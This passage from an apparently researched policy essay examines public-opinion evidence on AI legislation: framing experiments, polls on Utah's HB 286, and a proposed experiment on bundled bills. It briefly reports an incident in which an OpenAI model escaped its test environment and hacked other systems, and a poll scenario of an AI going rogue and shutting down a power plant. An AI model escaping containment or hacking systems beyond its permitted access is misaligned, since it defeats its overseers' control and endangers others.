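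Jacobson and colleagues also compared four cases of AI legislation. In 2021, Colorado passed a law on discrimination by insurers' software on a party-line vote. A year later, a Colorado bill on facial recognition won more Republican support, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance bill, even though it temporarily stopped police and schools from acquiring the technology. So Republicans weren't just voting for whichever bill had lighter duties. The framing may have helped, since racial discrimination was only one of several problems raised in the facial-recognition debate. But the 2022 bill also had six academics testifying for it and only two witnesses against it, while insurance companies had testified in large numbers against the 2021 bill.

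### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract people

A child-safety group might refuse to add frontier rules to its bill because it fears talk of catastrophe will make people care less about children. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested a broader version of this worry. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

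Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential threats from AI, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

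The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk, increasing AI's perceived capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected concern about immediate harms. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

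| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

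If the headlines distracted people, these changes should be negative, but only one is. Its p-value is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop. The unadjusted p-value for impact in June, 0.45, implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely.

This is good evidence that reading about catastrophe doesn't make people care less about present harms, at least right afterwards, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open how institutions set their agendas and divide their attention and money. For example, a survey of individuals could not have detected the competition for committee time behind Senator Cruz's cancelled markup.

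### Which harms people want rules for

Warning of catastrophe seems to be a poor way to get people to act. In a message test with 1,063 respondents, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about jobs and children motivated people most and messages about existential risk least. The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups, so they have a professional interest in which messages work. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a similar result from a larger British trial. The Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, and reading about human extinction did the least to make them willing to act.

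Willingness to campaign is different from support for a rule. The most useful comparison of support for rules comes from a survey of almost 6,200 voters by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has publicly opposed preemption. The survey, reported in Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked whether AI companies should face "major financial fines or penalties" in five scenarios. The penalty was the same each time, so differences in support should mostly reflect the harm.

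| What the AI system did | Support for major fines or penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Voters were as willing to punish a company for a catastrophe as for a teenager's death. This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants thought existential risks much less likely than immediate ones. Someone can doubt that AI will ever help a terrorist and still want the company fined if it does. But most frontier bills require companies to publish plans and pay auditors even when nothing has gone wrong, and that is harder to support than a fine after a disaster. The scenarios also leave out deepfakes and discrimination.

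*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which reports on focus groups run by the consultancy Engagious, fits this explanation. In July and August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women rated messages about AI risk as they listened. Participants supported six specific policies, including incident reporting and a way to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these policies to the general idea of "more regulation".

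The messages started with current problems, such as harm to children, and moved on to catastrophe. In July, the script supported the catastrophic part with warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives found unconvincing. In August, it instead used the incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face. Engagious reports a sizable effect, which suggests that a real event can make the case for addressing catastrophic risk more persuasive, as individual victims have done for child safety. But the consultants changed other parts of the script at the same time and published no figures. No group heard about catastrophe without first hearing about current harms, so the tests can't show whether starting with those harms helped.

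*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used a stricter method, a conjoint experiment. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries saw pairs of imaginary proposals with varying features and chose which they preferred. A proposal that put safety ahead of innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that did the opposite. That was about four times the gap between government and company control, and it was similar for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. However, the proposals described broad aims and didn't include audits, fines or safety plans.

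### The polls on Utah's HB 286

The best-known poll on a combined bill covered Utah's HB 286, which would have required plans for both catastrophic risk and child safety. Public Opinion Strategies conducted it in January 2026 for the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, two groups promoting the bill. According to Deseret News (2026), more than 90 percent of Utah voters supported every component of the bill, and 61 percent opposed President Trump's order against state AI laws.

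The bill's press release, carried in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, describes the main question more exactly. Ninety percent of voters favored requiring developers to adopt safety protocols to "manage critical risks and protect children", and 76 percent strongly favored this. The headline described this as 90 percent support for "the bill".

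That question can't show whether the frontier half of HB 286 was popular, because a parent who cared only about chatbots would have said yes, and so would someone who cared only about biological weapons. As described, the question also mentions no fines, costs or opponents. A national Gallup survey has a similar problem. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80 percent of adults would keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, but people worried only about stolen data would agree too.

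The Institute for Family Studies also used its survey to support HB 286. Its *Utah Poll* (2026) predicted that the bill would be popular because most of the roughly 500 Utah voters surveyed wanted companies fined for harming children or the public. A Deseret News op-ed used the same survey to urge legislators to pass the bill. But the survey had no question about HB 286, which would have fined companies for breaking its rules, such as by ignoring their own safety plans, and not simply for causing harm.

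A third Utah poll seems to contradict the first two. In *Utah & AI*, Monson (2026) reports a Sutherland Institute survey of 1,147 voters, conducted while the legislature was considering HB 286. Voters said parents should be most responsible for keeping children safe with AI and government least responsible. Monson concludes that they want general guidelines, not intrusive laws.

The survey doesn't really support that conclusion, because a voter can expect parents to supervise their children and still want the company to have a safety plan. In the same poll, at least 73 percent supported some regulation of AI in every area except family life, where the question may have confused people. Third Way's *Proceed with Caution* similarly found that 52 percent of voters nationally thought parents should be primarily responsible for children's safety online, and 83 percent supported safety standards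 for chatbots that children use.

### From an answer to a vote

HB 286 never reached a final House vote, despite polling at 90 percent. The article that first reported the poll shows that Cullimore already had doubts about the bill three weeks before the White House sent its letter, though he expected senators to support Fiefia's separate chatbot bill. So he distinguished between two kinds of regulation that the poll's main question had combined.

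Clicking on an email is even weaker evidence of how a legislator would vote than answering a poll. A legislator who opposes AI regulation might click to learn what its supporters are planning, or an assistant might be reading the email. Legislators also risk nothing by clicking or answering a poll, whereas a vote on an amendment is usually public, concerns exact wording, and may anger party leaders or a large employer.

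Support for a policy also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 57 percent supported banning a local data center if it would otherwise operate without AI-specific rules, but 38 percent did if it would otherwise operate with mandatory safeguards. Similarly, a legislator may vote to weaken a provision because the alternative is no bill at all, and a poll about only the stronger version would not capture this.

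Public opinion should matter more to legislators if it changes how people vote. Toscano and Stone tested this by randomly varying a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI. Voters in both parties favored candidates who wanted AI companies held liable for harms to children. In the states where Trump did best, supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates, even among Republican-leaning voters. They warn against taking the reported shifts literally. They didn't test a candidate who supported catastrophic-risk rules, so the experiment can't show whether supporting them would win or lose votes.

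### An experiment on package bills

No published experiment appears to have compared a package bill with separate bills. A Massachusetts poll came fairly close in July 2026, when the state's Senate was about to debate an economic development bill that would require major AI developers to create safety frameworks. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that three-quarters of voters supported the AI regulations, but this doesn't measure support for putting them in an economic development bill.

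HB 286 would be a good basis for an experiment because its two plans have nearly the same contents. Researchers could change the harm while keeping the duties and fines the same. They would randomly assign people to read about a bill with only the child protection plan, only the catastrophic-risk plan, or both. A fourth group would vote on the two plans as separate bills.

Let $S_C$, $S_F$ and $S_{CF}$ be support for the child-safety bill, the frontier bill and the combined bill. Adding frontier rules to the child-safety bill changes its support by $S_{CF} - S_C$, while adding child-safety rules to the frontier bill changes its support by $S_{CF} - S_F$. If support were 80, 65 and 74 percent, respectively, the combined bill would have 6 points less support than the child-safety bill and 9 points more than the frontier bill. The sponsors could therefore disagree about combining the bills even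 if each correctly judged the effect on their own bill's support.

People who read the combined bill should also vote on an amendment deleting the catastrophic-risk plan, and then on the bill that remains. This would show whether those who dislike the plan would reject the whole bill or only remove the plan. Researchers could tell half of each group that the White House opposes the bill, because its opposition probably mattered more in Utah than voters' opinions.

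The number of people needed in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $d$ is about

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is the typical level of support. Detecting a 5-point difference when support is around 70 percent takes about 1,300 people per group, or 5,300 in total, fewer than the Institute for Family Studies surveyed. Testing the effect of White House opposition within each group would take more.

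Getting enough legislators would be much harder. If only 129 replied, as in the 2021 survey, each group would have about 32 members, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 32 percentage points. Researchers could instead email every state legislator a link to one version of the bill, but they would again be measuring clicks.
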